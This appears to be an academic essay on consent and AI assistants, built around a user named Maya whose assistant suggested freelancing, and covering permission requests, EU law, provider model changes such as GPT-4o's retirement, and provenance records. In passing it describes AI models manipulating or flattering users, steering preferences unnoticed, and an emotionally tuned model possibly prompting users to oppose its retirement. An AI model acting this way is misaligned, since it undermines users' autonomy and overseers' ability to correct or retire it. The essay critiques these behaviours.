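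Consenting in advance to changes in one's own thinking is harder. When Maya opened her account, nobody could have told her that she would complain about her hours one evening, read about freelancing and come to want it. The provider could have warned her only that conversations may influence what users want. Changes in what she wanted would also affect how she later judged the arrangement.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we turn to AI systems* argues that people must be able to notice an influence, evaluate it against their own goals and contest it. On the first day, Maya can't do any of this for changes that haven't happened yet.

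In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) imagine Reko, who gets an assistant to help with his work schedule, his children's hobbies and his old friendships. It goes well at first, but he later feels that the assistant is making his choices. They think that how we should judge such a user depends partly on whether he opted in and knew the risks. They also warn that he may find it hard to stop, because the assistant can be addictive and his own abilities may have weakened. Reko could have accepted a general risk of dependence, but he could not have agreed to hand over particular decisions that nobody had foreseen.

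People agree to open-ended changes in themselves. Students can't know what university will teach them to care about, and new parents can't know how a child will change them, but they consent to the process and its general risks. A user can do the same with an assistant. But agreeing to be influenced doesn't authorise acts that the influence makes attractive, so the assistant has to ask about those separately. A professor who gets a student interested in pottery, for example, doesn't thereby get permission to resign from the student's job on their behalf. The initial agreement also can't settle what the provider may later do to the assistant.

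### Asking at the time

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that one task can set off a cascade of actions across several services. It predicts that constant requests for consent would fail because users would answer them out of habit, as they did with cookie banners. Withdrawing consent is also difficult, because another AI agent may continue as if it still had permission.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) looked at five commercial agents. These tended to offer only one alternative to constant permission requests, which was to let AI-based safeguards decide. Users couldn't always control those safeguards.

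Another approach is to predict what the user would say. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a study of people's permission decisions to build a model that predicts them. Its predictions were correct 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time when they were high-confidence. This could spare users many questions, though about one in 18 high-confidence predictions would be wrong.

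Correctly predicting that someone would agree isn't the same as getting their consent. If a neighbour rightly guesses that Maya would lend her car, he still has to ask. Maya could authorise a predictor to decide for her, which would be sensible for routine access to her calendar. It would be a bad way to decide about her resignation, partly because the predictor might be learning from earlier decisions that the assistant had influenced.

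*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests when an assistant should stop to ask. Participants cared whether an action matched what they had wanted, whether they could undo it and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. Sending Maya's letter would be hard to undo, so it is worth interrupting her to ask first, even if she has let the assistant answer her other email for months.

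### Approving afterwards

Suppose instead that the assistant sends the letter overnight without asking, and in the morning Maya says that's fine. The law of agency, which covers people who act for others, lets someone later adopt an unauthorized act done in their name, but generally only if they know the important facts about it. So Maya would need a clear account of what the assistant sent and why.

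Her approval may settle who is responsible for the letter from now on, but the assistant still had no permission when it sent it. Her approval is also weak evidence that she would have agreed the night before, because she now has to live with the result, and choice-blindness experiments show that people often defend choices they never made.

Approval afterwards means more when the person can still undo the act. If Maya's manager offers to ignore the letter until Friday and she asks for it to stand, her request is very close to ordinary consent.

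### If the assistant is part of the user

Maya may need to know about the assistant's influence if it is separate from her mind. But if it is part of her mind, as the extended mind thesis allows, its suggestion was her own reasoning, and there seems to be nothing to disclose. Strangely, a provider would then owe the least disclosure to the users who depend on its assistant most, and could reduce its duties by making the assistant harder to think without.

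The dilemma may rarely arise when an assistant asks for permission, because an assistant that can send letters on its own is probably too autonomous to be an extender in Hernández-Orallo and Vold's sense. But the problem remains, because the suggestion came earlier, in a conversation.

A better answer is that people need to know about a part of their mind if someone else controls it. A hearing implant may be as much a part of its wearer as an ear, but if the manufacturer could make some voices louder than others, the wearer would need to know, because the manufacturer would be influencing whom they listened to. Manzini and colleagues point out that a machine's developers are always a third party to its use. Maya and the provider are separate parties whether or not the assistant is part of her mind, so the provider can owe her an explanation even if the assistant can't.

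Telakivi and colleagues support this answer by arguing that a device might be part of someone's thinking process without being part of the agent who makes the decision. They also cite Clowes, Smart and Heersmink's view that the biggest open questions about manipulation and autonomy stay the same whether the device is part of the mind or only affects it from outside.

They also consider drawing the boundary case by case, so that a device counts as part of the agent when it makes responsible action possible and as external when it gets in the way. This would not help much in deciding what to disclose, because Maya would have to know whether the assistant had served her well before she could tell whether anyone owed her an explanation.

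The answer based on control also has a limit. Suppose Maya runs a freely available model on her own laptop, where its developer can't alter it. The developer's training still shapes the model's suggestions, much as parents' influence outlasts their control. But nobody else now controls that part of her mind, so the case for disclosure has to rest on something else.

The case for disclosure can rest on the fact that people forget important things even about their own thoughts. Suppose Maya had come up with the idea of freelancing by herself, at two in the morning after a row with her manager, and had since forgotten the row. A friend who reminded her of it would be telling her something useful, even though the idea was entirely hers. So even if the assistant is part of her, it may still have something to disclose. What she needs to know depends on the decision she is making.

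### A rule for disclosing where an idea came from

Beauchamp and Faden explain that doctors need to disclose only the material risks, which are those a reasonable patient needs to understand to choose among the alternatives. A similar rule would require an assistant to tell the user where an idea came from when knowing this could change the user's decision.

Taken literally, this rule requires too much, because the origin of almost any idea could change a decision. Someone might leave the anchovies out of a sauce just because a machine had suggested them. The rule should also depend on how much the change would matter. One way to do this is to multiply the chance that knowing the origin would change the decision by the loss this would avoid, and compare the result with the burden of telling the user. The figures below are invented, and one unit is the bother of reading a one-line notice.

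| Act | Chance that knowing changes the decision | Loss avoided if it does | Expected benefit | Tell the user first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding anchovies to a shopping list | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | No |
| Posting a freelance profile that Maya can delete | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | No |
| Sending the resignation letter | 0.05 | 5,000 | 250 | Yes |

The letter's figure is high because the letter is hard to undo. Telling Maya would be worthwhile even if only one person in a thousand would change their mind. Posting the profile doesn't justify an interruption on its own, but fifty acts like it would bring the expected benefit to 25, so a single monthly summary of all fifty would be worth reading.

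Labels on AI-written political messages did little to reduce their effect, so telling a user only that an idea came from the assistant may change little. The assistant should therefore disclose something more useful. Before sending the letter, it could say, "I first suggested freelancing the evening you were upset about your hours. We haven't looked at a transfer or shorter hours." This corrects the double counting and tells Maya which options she may have missed.

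Someone also has to judge which facts could change a user's decision, and a provider may find it convenient to assume that none would. The reasonable-person standard helps, since most people would want to know, for instance, if a company had paid for the suggestion. But it can miss what matters to an individual. If Maya has told the assistant that she never takes career advice from a machine, its role is material to her even if most people wouldn't care.

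Breaking the rule wouldn't automatically invalidate consent. The assistant should mention its role because this could change Maya's mind, but leaving it out puts her consent in serious doubt only if the reminder would have changed her mind. Faden and Beauchamp require substantial, not complete, understanding. If Maya would have told the assistant to send the letter even after hearing the reminder, her consent was good enough.

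### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. This consent covers the use of personal data, such as the assistant's notes about Maya, but not her resignation or the assistant's influence on her. The provider may not need consent, because the regulation allows other grounds for using data, such as carrying out a contract. Where the provider does rely on consent, it must be specific, so a blanket agreement to every future use is not valid.

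The GDPR's fairness principle also requires companies to present choices about data neutrally, and the European Data Protection Board regards manipulative design as a violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Maya could also ask for a copy of her data, and might find the forgotten suggestion in it. As of 1 July 2026, EU legislators were still considering a proposal to amend the GDPR, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported.

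Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

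The non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret parts of the ban broadly. They apply it to manipulation that nobody intended, since a system can learn to manipulate from training data or human feedback. Under the guidelines, an informed decision includes understanding how the system may affect one's own behaviour, which is close to the rule about disclosing origins. *Recital 29* of the Act explains that the ban also covers techniques people notice but can't resist, and harm that accumulates over time.

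The ban's other conditions are hard to meet. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion and suggest that short-term, reversible effects may not be significant harm. Maya's assistant made an honest suggestion, so the ban wouldn't apply however badly freelancing went. If it had invented layoffs to frighten her into resigning, that could be a deceptive technique, and the loss of her salary might well be significant harm. The guidelines treat accidental falsehoods more leniently if the provider warned users about them and took precautions.

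The ban took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. About a year after the ban began, another post in the Future of Privacy Forum's series reported that no authority had announced any action under the Act's prohibitions. A July 2026 amendment added a ban, effective that December, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act* page still lists harmful manipulation among the banned practices.

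Neither law clearly requires an assistant to remind people that it suggested the plan they are about to carry out.

### When a model completes the words of consent

*Recital 29* mentions machine-brain interfaces as a possible route for manipulation. They could also cause problems without manipulation if a language model helped to produce the words of consent. In a hypothetical case, a paralysed patient speaks through a device that reads brain signals and uses a language model to predict the most likely words. A doctor asks whether to go ahead with an operation. The signals are unclear, but they fit "no" four times as well as "yes". The model has learned that people usually agree when doctors ask this, so before considering the signals, it treats "yes" as nine times as likely as "no". Combining the two gives odds of 9 to 4 in favour of "yes", or a probability of about 69%, so the device says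 "yes".

The patient may be competent, well informed and free from pressure, but has not authorised the operation. Calling the device part of the patient's mind wouldn't change that, because the device guessed the "yes" from what other people usually say. The patient may welcome the same guesswork when chatting with family, where a wrong word does little harm.

For questions of consent, the device could start by treating both answers as equally likely. The same signals would then give "no" a probability of 80%. The doctor could also ask whether to cancel the operation, since a device that leans towards "yes" would probably output "yes" to both questions. If the patient can move their eyes, they could confirm the answer without using the model.

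## Consent to changes the provider makes

Maya can stop her assistant from sending a letter, but she has little say over the provider's changes to it. Overnight, the provider could replace the model, delete a stored note or make the replies more cautious. If she rarely uses the assistant, such a change matters about as much as a new website layout, but if she thinks with it every day, she seems to have a stronger claim to be asked first.

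### From Otto's notebook to software updates

The philosophical case for that claim starts with Clark and Chalmers's remark that interfering with someone's surroundings can matter morally as much as interfering with the person. In 2016 the philosophers J. Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos applied this to phones, arguing that if a phone has become part of someone's mind, deliberately destroying it could be a kind of personal assault, comparable to damaging the brain.

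Carter later described two less obvious kinds of interference, planting a belief and erasing one, which leave the device working. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, illustrate the first with an intruder who changes the museum's address in Otto's notebook to 43rd Street while he sleeps. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, the intruder has changed what he believes before he wakes up. Tearing out the page would erase the belief. In Maya's case, the provider might add a false note that she dislikes risk, or delete the savings figure she asked the assistant to remember.

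Cassinadri (2025) explains in *The Right to Mental Integrity* that, on Carter's account, a planted attitude is not the person's own if the planting bypassed their powers of judgment and they can't give the attitude up or weaken it. Maya could correct a false note once she saw it, so the notes she never sees are the more serious danger.

Vold and Hernández-Orallo draw the broadest conclusion in *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health*. They say that, on a strict reading of the extended mind thesis, modifying an AI extender is comparable to modifying the brain, so manufacturers would need informed consent for any update, discontinuation or access to the data. Taken literally, this would let every user with an extended mind veto a company's changes to its product.

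### Why a general rule fails

Clowes and colleagues test such a rule on a display that gives its wearer facts about women's basketball. The manufacturer finds and fixes a bug that made some of the facts wrong. If the display is part of the wearer's mind, the manufacturer has changed the wearer's beliefs without permission. But the wearer uses the display to get accurate facts, and leaving the bug in place would seem worse. Asking first would achieve little, since hardly anyone would object. The manufacturer would also need a way to contact users, whose privacy might be safer if they stayed anonymous.

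Security updates raise a similar problem, because a company that waits for permission leaves its users open to attack. An app may also depend on other online services, and if those change, refusing the update may stop the app from working.

Clowes and colleagues allow that updates may be harmful. They describe Anna, an architect whose ability to solve design problems depends on her software. A drastic redesign could make her doubt abilities she had thought of as her own.

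Another problem with a rule that protects only extended minds is that a company must first find out which users have them. It would have to track how often each person consults the service and how readily they trust the answers, so a rule meant to protect privacy would lead to closer monitoring.

A complete ban on access to the data wouldn't work for assistants anyway, since the provider's computers have to process Maya's messages to answer them, but how the provider uses the messages afterwards is a separate question. Clowes and colleagues imagine a company that anonymises its users' data, trains a system on it to predict which voters are easy to influence, and then uses the system on some of the same users, whom the anonymisation does little to protect.

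### A narrower rule

A narrower rule could depend on the kind of change rather than on whose mind it affects. The provider would need permission to change how an assistant guides its users' judgment, unless the change only makes the assistant better at something users already rely on it for, or the service couldn't run securely without it. This rule allows the bug fix and the security update without permission. It also requires no extra surveillance, because the provider can offer every user the same choice.

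It is hard to decide what counts as an improvement in advice about how to live, because such advice can't be checked the way a basketball result can. If the provider made Maya's assistant favour steady employment more, Maya might see bias in a change that the engineers might consider a correction. The first exception should therefore cover only improvements that users could check against a standard they already accept.

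It is also unclear what happens if Maya refuses. Consent normally concerns what others may do to someone, and refusing it doesn't oblige them to keep providing a service. A piano teacher can retire without her pupils' permission, but if she has agreed to prepare one of them for an exam in June, she shouldn't leave in May with a day's notice. So asking permission makes sense when a provider changes an assistant that continues to run. If the provider withdraws the assistant, it should give users notice and help them with the transition.

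| Change | What the provider owes users under the narrower rule |
|---|---|
| Correcting a wrong basketball result | A public note at most |
| Closing a security hole | An explanation if the assistant will work differently |
| Making career advice favour steady jobs | A request for permission |
| Letting advertisers pay for a place in the advice | A request for permission |
| Putting a new model behind the same chat window | A choice between the models while both are running |
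| Withdrawing a model | Notice, time to adapt and a copy of the user's records |

Some users need more than advance notice of a change. Clowes and colleagues imagine people with Alzheimer's disease who test a memory app and come to depend on it. The company then redesigns the app for millions of others and can no longer afford to maintain the prototype. A comparison of total benefits would favour the redesign, while a strict view of the early users' rights would forbid it. The narrower rule would let the company withdraw the prototype with a month's warning, but that would be little use to people who may be unable to learn a new system. The company should have planned for the prototype's withdrawal before it recruited them.

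### Whether mental integrity includes devices

Some philosophers and lawyers approach these questions through a right to mental integrity, which broadly protects people's minds from interference they haven't agreed to. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already guarantees respect for everyone's "physical and mental integrity", though it doesn't define mental integrity.

Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, ask what the right to mental integrity would cover if the extended mind thesis were true, without arguing that it is. They conclude that tearing a page out of Otto's notebook could then violate his mental integrity, just as altering his brain would. They also discuss Rita Leggett, a woman with epilepsy whose brain implant warned her of coming seizures and, she felt, gave her new abilities. After several years, the manufacturer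 was short of money and forced her to have the implant removed, which caused emotional harm that lasted for years.

On the usual view that the mind is inside the head, the removal may have violated Leggett's right because it distressed her. If the implant was part of her mind, the removal itself interfered with her mind, and she wouldn't need to prove any further harm. Tesink and colleagues accept that the same reasoning applies to imprisonment, which separates people from their phones and familiar surroundings. Some readers will see this as a reason to reform prisons, and others as a sign that the right has become too broad.

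Cassinadri proposes limits on the right. A second patient in the same trial had the same kind of implant, but it made her feel sick all the time and not in control. Close integration alone therefore doesn't show that a device deserves protection as part of the person. Cassinadri would extend the right only to devices that have also become part of someone's sense of self, and would put protecting the person from the device ahead of protecting the device from outsiders. If an assistant had begun to manipulate Maya, this priority would support a provider that stopped it, however much she had come to depend on it.

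Cassinadri also counts an interference as a violation only if it bypasses the person's reasoning, lacks their informed consent and causes mental harm. A trivial change to an app's settings wouldn't qualify. This supports a narrower rule, though Cassinadri admits that nobody has clearly distinguished trivial influences from significant ones.

In a well-known definition by Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno, an interference threatens mental integrity only if the person hasn't authorised it. Others reply that someone could freely choose brain stimulation and end up alienated from their own thoughts, so consent doesn't guarantee that the mind stays intact. Cassinadri argues that people may knowingly trade some of their mental integrity for a benefit, for example by accepting a slight change of personality to relieve an illness, but may not give up the basic ability to control their own minds.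 By that standard, Maya could agree to a blunter assistant, but not to terms of service that let the provider shape her wishes however it liked.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

The best-documented case of users objecting to a provider's change is OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024 that many people liked for its warmth. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older model for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

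OpenAI ended up giving 15 days' notice, announcing on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). It acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their work and had preferred the model's style. But it said that newer models offered improvements based on their feedback, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people used. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* puts the number of users affected at about 800,000. Since OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers, the 0.1% doesn't show how many people would have chosen it if everyone had had access.

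According to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI let business and education customers keep using GPT-4o in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, longer than other users. In May, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3, so it could probably have given more notice for GPT-4o.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One user had lost a "partner in my creative business". Another had named the assistant Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

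Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, used a language model to sort a much larger set of 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its replies. Only 11% mentioned personalised help or a history of working together. Wu's checks on the sorting are still preliminary. Both studies cover only people who used the hashtag, so they can't show how most users felt.

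These posts fit the extended mind argument less well than they might seem to. Someone who mourns Rui has lost a companion, and people don't usually regard their friends as parts of their own minds. One user in Lai's study wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," and that too describes a relationship with someone else. The people who had built GPT-4o into their work are more like Otto. But the others also had a complaint, since losing a companion can hurt whether or not it was part of one's mind.

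GPT-4o may also have helped create the demand to keep it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety concern. This weakens the protests as evidence that GPT-4o was good for its users. It weakens them much less as evidence that losing the model hurt them, and it doesn't affect the argument that OpenAI should have warned people.

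### What consent could have meant

In August 2025, OpenAI could have asked users whether they wanted to switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5. It evidently could keep both models running, because it soon did so for paying customers. It could have sought consent from at least those customers by explaining how the models differed and letting them choose.

By February 2026, requiring everyone's consent would have meant running GPT-4o until the last user agreed to give it up. A more realistic approach would have been to tell people at signup that models are temporary and to guarantee a minimum notice period, so they could decide how much to rely on a model. Lai also suggests archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. These would make it easier to give up a model, though a saved conversation can't reproduce it.

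Many of the protesters wanted accountability rather than a veto. Among the posts that made specific demands, Wu found that 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, 42% called for it to restore or keep GPT-4o, and only 1% asked for compensation or similar remedies. Lai found that about half of the posts describing the change as forced or imposed also used the language of rights, compared with about 15% of the rest. Only 31 posts used such strong wording, but the pattern suggests that people resented having no choice as well as losing the model.

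OpenAI also changed which model answered users while GPT-4o was still available. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. In one respect this is harder to justify than retiring a model, because a user who doesn't notice the switch can't object or go elsewhere. But OpenAI presented it as a safety measure, and such measures may not need each user's permission.

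### Restrictions that protect people

*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* argues that safety restrictions change the conditions under which people think. Its examples include switching models during sensitive conversations, reminding people to take a break, and cutting long conversations short. Some people, including some neurodivergent users, reason best in long exchanges, so a restriction that looks minor to an engineer may take away their most effective way of thinking. The argument doesn't depend on the extended mind thesis. The paper holds that even if the assistant only supports someone's reasoning from outside, a provider that disrupts this support needs a justification proportionate to what the user loses.

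According to the paper, restrictions can also create misleading evidence in their own favour. If a provider makes long conversations difficult, people will have fewer of them, and the provider may conclude that few people wanted them. The paper proposes a public register of such changes, with the evidence for each, and a way for users to challenge how a restriction applies to them.

Providers owe users a good reason for restricting what an assistant will do, but they don't always need users' consent, because they have duties that no user can waive. Suppose someone asks an assistant to help find a former partner who has moved away to escape them. Refusing limits what the user can work out, but helping could endanger the former partner, who never agreed to that risk.

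Vulnerable users are a harder case because the restriction is meant to protect the person who objects to it. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. If it had needed each user's permission, the people who most enjoyed the flattery might have refused. Their refusal would have been poor evidence of what was good for them, just as high ratings are poor evidence about conversations that distort people's beliefs.

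A provider could abuse that argument by dismissing any complaint as a symptom of dependence. The paper objects to this, although it accepts that providers have a duty of care and that children and people in crisis face real risks. It argues for safeguards aimed at harms with clear evidence, and points out that doctors who prescribe addictive drugs assess each patient instead of assuming that all of them will become dependent. But a provider could assess individual users only by examining their private conversations, which brings back the surveillance problem. Restricting everyone avoids some of that scrutiny, but it burdens people who were never at risk.

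A provider can at least base its case on evidence other than the complaints, such as how often a restriction prevents harm and how often it interrupts useful work. It can also tell users what it is doing. If Maya were in distress and the system moved her to a more cautious model, the provider could tell her so on the screen and explain why, even if she couldn't switch back.

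## What could make user signals trustworthy again

Maya can learn what the provider has changed from a model-switch notice, but the notice doesn't help with what happened in her own conversations. She has forgotten who suggested her plan, she couldn't see how the suggestion influenced her, and she may have done much of her reflecting with the same assistant. General warnings about bias didn't reduce the influence of slanted autocomplete, so a useful measure has to do more than warn.

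### Records made while working

A provenance record is a log, made while someone works, of what the person and the assistant each contributed. It mainly addresses the problem of forgotten sources, because Maya could look up who first mentioned freelancing. Zindulka and colleagues point out that a human collaborator may keep notes or remember their own part, but a chatbot's user has no collaborator who can do this. In the University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), Zindulka calls it unrealistic to expect students to declare their AI use from memory and recommends documenting the process from the start. The team's memory experiment supports the claim about memory better than the recommendation, because none of its participants had a record to consult.

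In *The HaLLMark Effect*, Hoque, Mashiat and colleagues (2023) tested HaLLMark, an editor that puts GPT-4 beside the text and records what the writer takes from it. When a writer pastes in the model's words, HaLLMark colours them orange and links them to the prompt that produced them. A chart shows the AI's share of the text. Thirteen creative writers each spent 20 minutes on a story with HaLLMark and 20 minutes on another with an ordinary chat window. On average, AI-written text made up 3.48% of the HaLLMark stories and 13.66% of the others. Writers also felt more comfortable publishing the HaLLMark story under their own name (4.92 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.39).

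These figures don't show that the HaLLMark stories contained fewer of the AI's ideas. Writers sent about as many prompts with or without it, and HaLLMark removes its orange highlighting from any words they change. One writer said the highlighting had encouraged them to modify the AI's text. But putting a chatbot's idea into one's own words makes people forget where it came from, so a record of wording could make that problem worse even as the figures improve. Writers can mark a passage as "AI-influenced", but only by hand, because the researchers found automatic detection too unreliable.

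*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a similar tool, which shows writers how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestion. People used it to decide when to paraphrase, which changes the words but may leave the idea unchanged.

Maya needs a record of where her ideas came from. *IdeationWeb* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a mind map for designers that gives human and AI ideas different colours. Its user study found better collaboration and creativity, but those findings don't show whether people later remember whose idea was whose. A single colour would also suit Maya's plan badly, because the plan began as a remark by the assistant and she developed it through a month of her own calculations.

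In *Who Shaped What?* (Sahni, Dierk and colleagues, 2026), 20 people edited photographs with an AI, marked which parts they considered their own, and then looked at a record of the session. Six reconsidered input they had overlooked or where an idea had come from. One had forgotten giving opinions about some buildings and now considered the buildings more of a joint effort. Another remembered making a request about a road but still credited the road to the AI, having given up on getting the one they wanted. The interview also prompted people to reconsider, so the record may not have been the only cause.

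The system gave its highest score for human involvement to any edit the user started, even though an earlier AI suggestion can prompt such an edit. One participant chose yellow boots because the AI had produced a yellow dress, and still considered the choice their own. Maya's record would therefore have to link her request to the suggestion a month earlier, and she should be the one to judge how much the suggestion mattered. Sahni and colleagues also recommend keeping the recorded events separate from the person's interpretation of them.

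### Showing the origin when asking permission

Maya won't benefit from a record she never opens, so the assistant could show her the relevant entry in the reminder it should give her before sending the letter. Seeing the entry would remind her of the source she has forgotten, and mentioning the missing options might also counter some of the influence she hasn't noticed.

Neither provenance study tested this. HaLLMark's writers saw their record while they wrote and the photo editors saw theirs afterwards, but neither group was being asked for permission. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest trial, though it tested questions instead of records. Its 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained deliberate errors. Before deciding whether to accept the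 work, one group looked for the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who answered the what-if question, but not reliably less often than the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, looking for assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than having no question. Participants rated the two questions together as the most helpful, though the combination didn't reliably reduce errors either.

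A note about origins may work better than a question, because it gives Maya a fact she lacks. The note should be quick to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. If the note linked to the exact exchange, Maya could read it in seconds, but she probably wouldn't read a month of transcripts.

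### Writing down a view first

People can also write down what they think before they see a suggestion. They can later compare their view with the one they started from, which makes the suggestion's influence easier to notice.

*AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions, committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation reduced uncritical acceptance more reliably than explanations did. But three interventions meant to force people to think failed in a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. The paper found no tests of such methods against manipulative design in longer conversations, which are closer to Maya's situation.

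Time matters too. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read a set of documents and write an essay defending a decision. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot during the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

| Chatbot available | Average essay score, 10 minutes | Average essay score, 30 minutes |
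|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who worked alone first wrote better essays when they had 30 minutes and worse ones when they had 10. This reversal was statistically reliable overall, but the pairwise differences between the 30-minute groups were not. With 30 minutes, people who got the chatbot late also wrote less one-sided essays than people who never had it, while making about as many arguments. So it may be best to think alone and then ask the assistant for objections. But the experiment measured essay quality, not whether the chatbot changed anyone's opinion.

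A written view is probably most useful when someone rereads it. The autocomplete experiment that recorded people's earlier opinions showed that stating a view beforehand doesn't protect them by itself.

It is hard to know when an assistant should ask for the user's own view before offering options. Maya was only complaining about her hours, and didn't know that a decision about her career was coming. The assistant could have first asked what she wanted to change and what she had already considered. Those questions would be reasonable when someone complains about a job, but tiresome if the complaint were about a slow printer.

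### Waiting and restating the plan alone

When people use the assistant to reflect on a decision, a delay before an irreversible act can help, provided they spend it away from the assistant. The delay is more useful if they also restate the decision. Maya, for example, would close the chat and write down what she was about to do, why, what she would be giving up and what would change her mind.

None of these trials tested a delay of days or a restatement before an irreversible act. Zhi and colleagues tested much shorter periods, comparing 10 minutes with 30. With the longer time, people who worked alone first scored three to four points higher, while those who had the chatbot only at the start scored 0.7 points higher and those who had it throughout scored 1.2 points higher. This suggests that extra time may help less once an assistant has set the direction.

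A restatement can also mislead, because Maya may only repeat the assistant's reasons. We learn more if she gets stuck, for example if she can't say why she ruled out shorter hours. And if a client needs an answer by Friday, she could lose the work by waiting.

### Discounting prompted requests

The assistant can also discount Maya's request. At its simplest, this means storing "asked for a resignation letter after I suggested freelancing" instead of "wants to be self-employed". The assistant would still write the letter, but it would give the request less weight when guessing what else she wants. The provider could likewise give her approval less weight when training the next model. This limits the damage from unnoticed influence without requiring Maya to do anything.

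Kanwal and Tran propose a broader limit, called bounded influence, on how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences compared with a baseline, such as a system that intervenes as little as possible. When nobody can observe the preferences directly, the comparison can use people's choices in one fixed decision. In an invented example, 8% of users who complain about their hours later ask for a resignation letter if the assistant only asks questions, and 20% do if it suggests options. The difference of 12 percentage points estimates the assistant's influence on the group, but it doesn't show whether Maya was among the people influenced or whether those people are better off.

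A low limit would also block changes that people want. According to Carroll and colleagues, most earlier technical work tried to remove every incentive for a system to influence its users. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) objects that users often consent to such changes, and proposes that systems learn how people want their preferences to change. Maya might want encouragement to take more risks. An assistant that knew this could discount her requests less, though it would have to make sure she hadn't got that wish from the assistant too.

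### Maya's resignation with the measures in place

On the first evening, Maya complains about her hours. The assistant asks what she would most like to change, and she types that she wants her evenings back and might ask to work fewer hours. The assistant suggests freelancing, among other options, only after she has answered. It saves her answer with a dated note that the assistant was the first to mention freelancing.

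A month later, she asks for the letter and the assistant writes it straight away. Before sending it, the assistant shows her the dated line and her original answer, and mentions that they never looked into shorter hours. It offers to hold the letter until Monday and suggests she first write down her reasons without its help. She can also tell it to send the letter now.

Suppose she waits. She writes half a page, realises she never asked her manager about shorter hours, and asks. The manager says no, and on Monday she tells the assistant to send the letter. Her "yes" is now much better evidence than it was in the original story, because one of her checks didn't depend on the assistant and could have changed her decision.

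She may still dismiss the notice without reading it. If she heard about freelancing from a friend the week before, the record overstates the assistant's influence. She may also have got the idea from another company's assistant, which keeps no record here. The assistant chooses which missing options to mention, so the notice influences her too. Even an accurate record can't show whether she would have wanted to freelance if nobody had suggested it.

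### Ease, privacy and paternalism

People use assistants because they are quick, and every question or delay makes them less convenient. But an assistant can keep a record or discount a request without interrupting anyone. Writers who tried HaLLMark didn't report much extra mental effort, though they used it for only 20 minutes and two wanted to be able to switch off the highlighting. Measures that do interrupt should be rare enough that people take them seriously.

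The privacy objection is stronger, because a record of how someone reached a decision can reveal more than the decision does. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries that ChatGPT had stored about 80 users who donated their data. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the entries without an explicit request, and 52% contained psychological information. One described a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. Maya's employer would learn a lot about her from a file like that. Hoque and colleagues also worry that publishers could use a tool meant for writers to police them.

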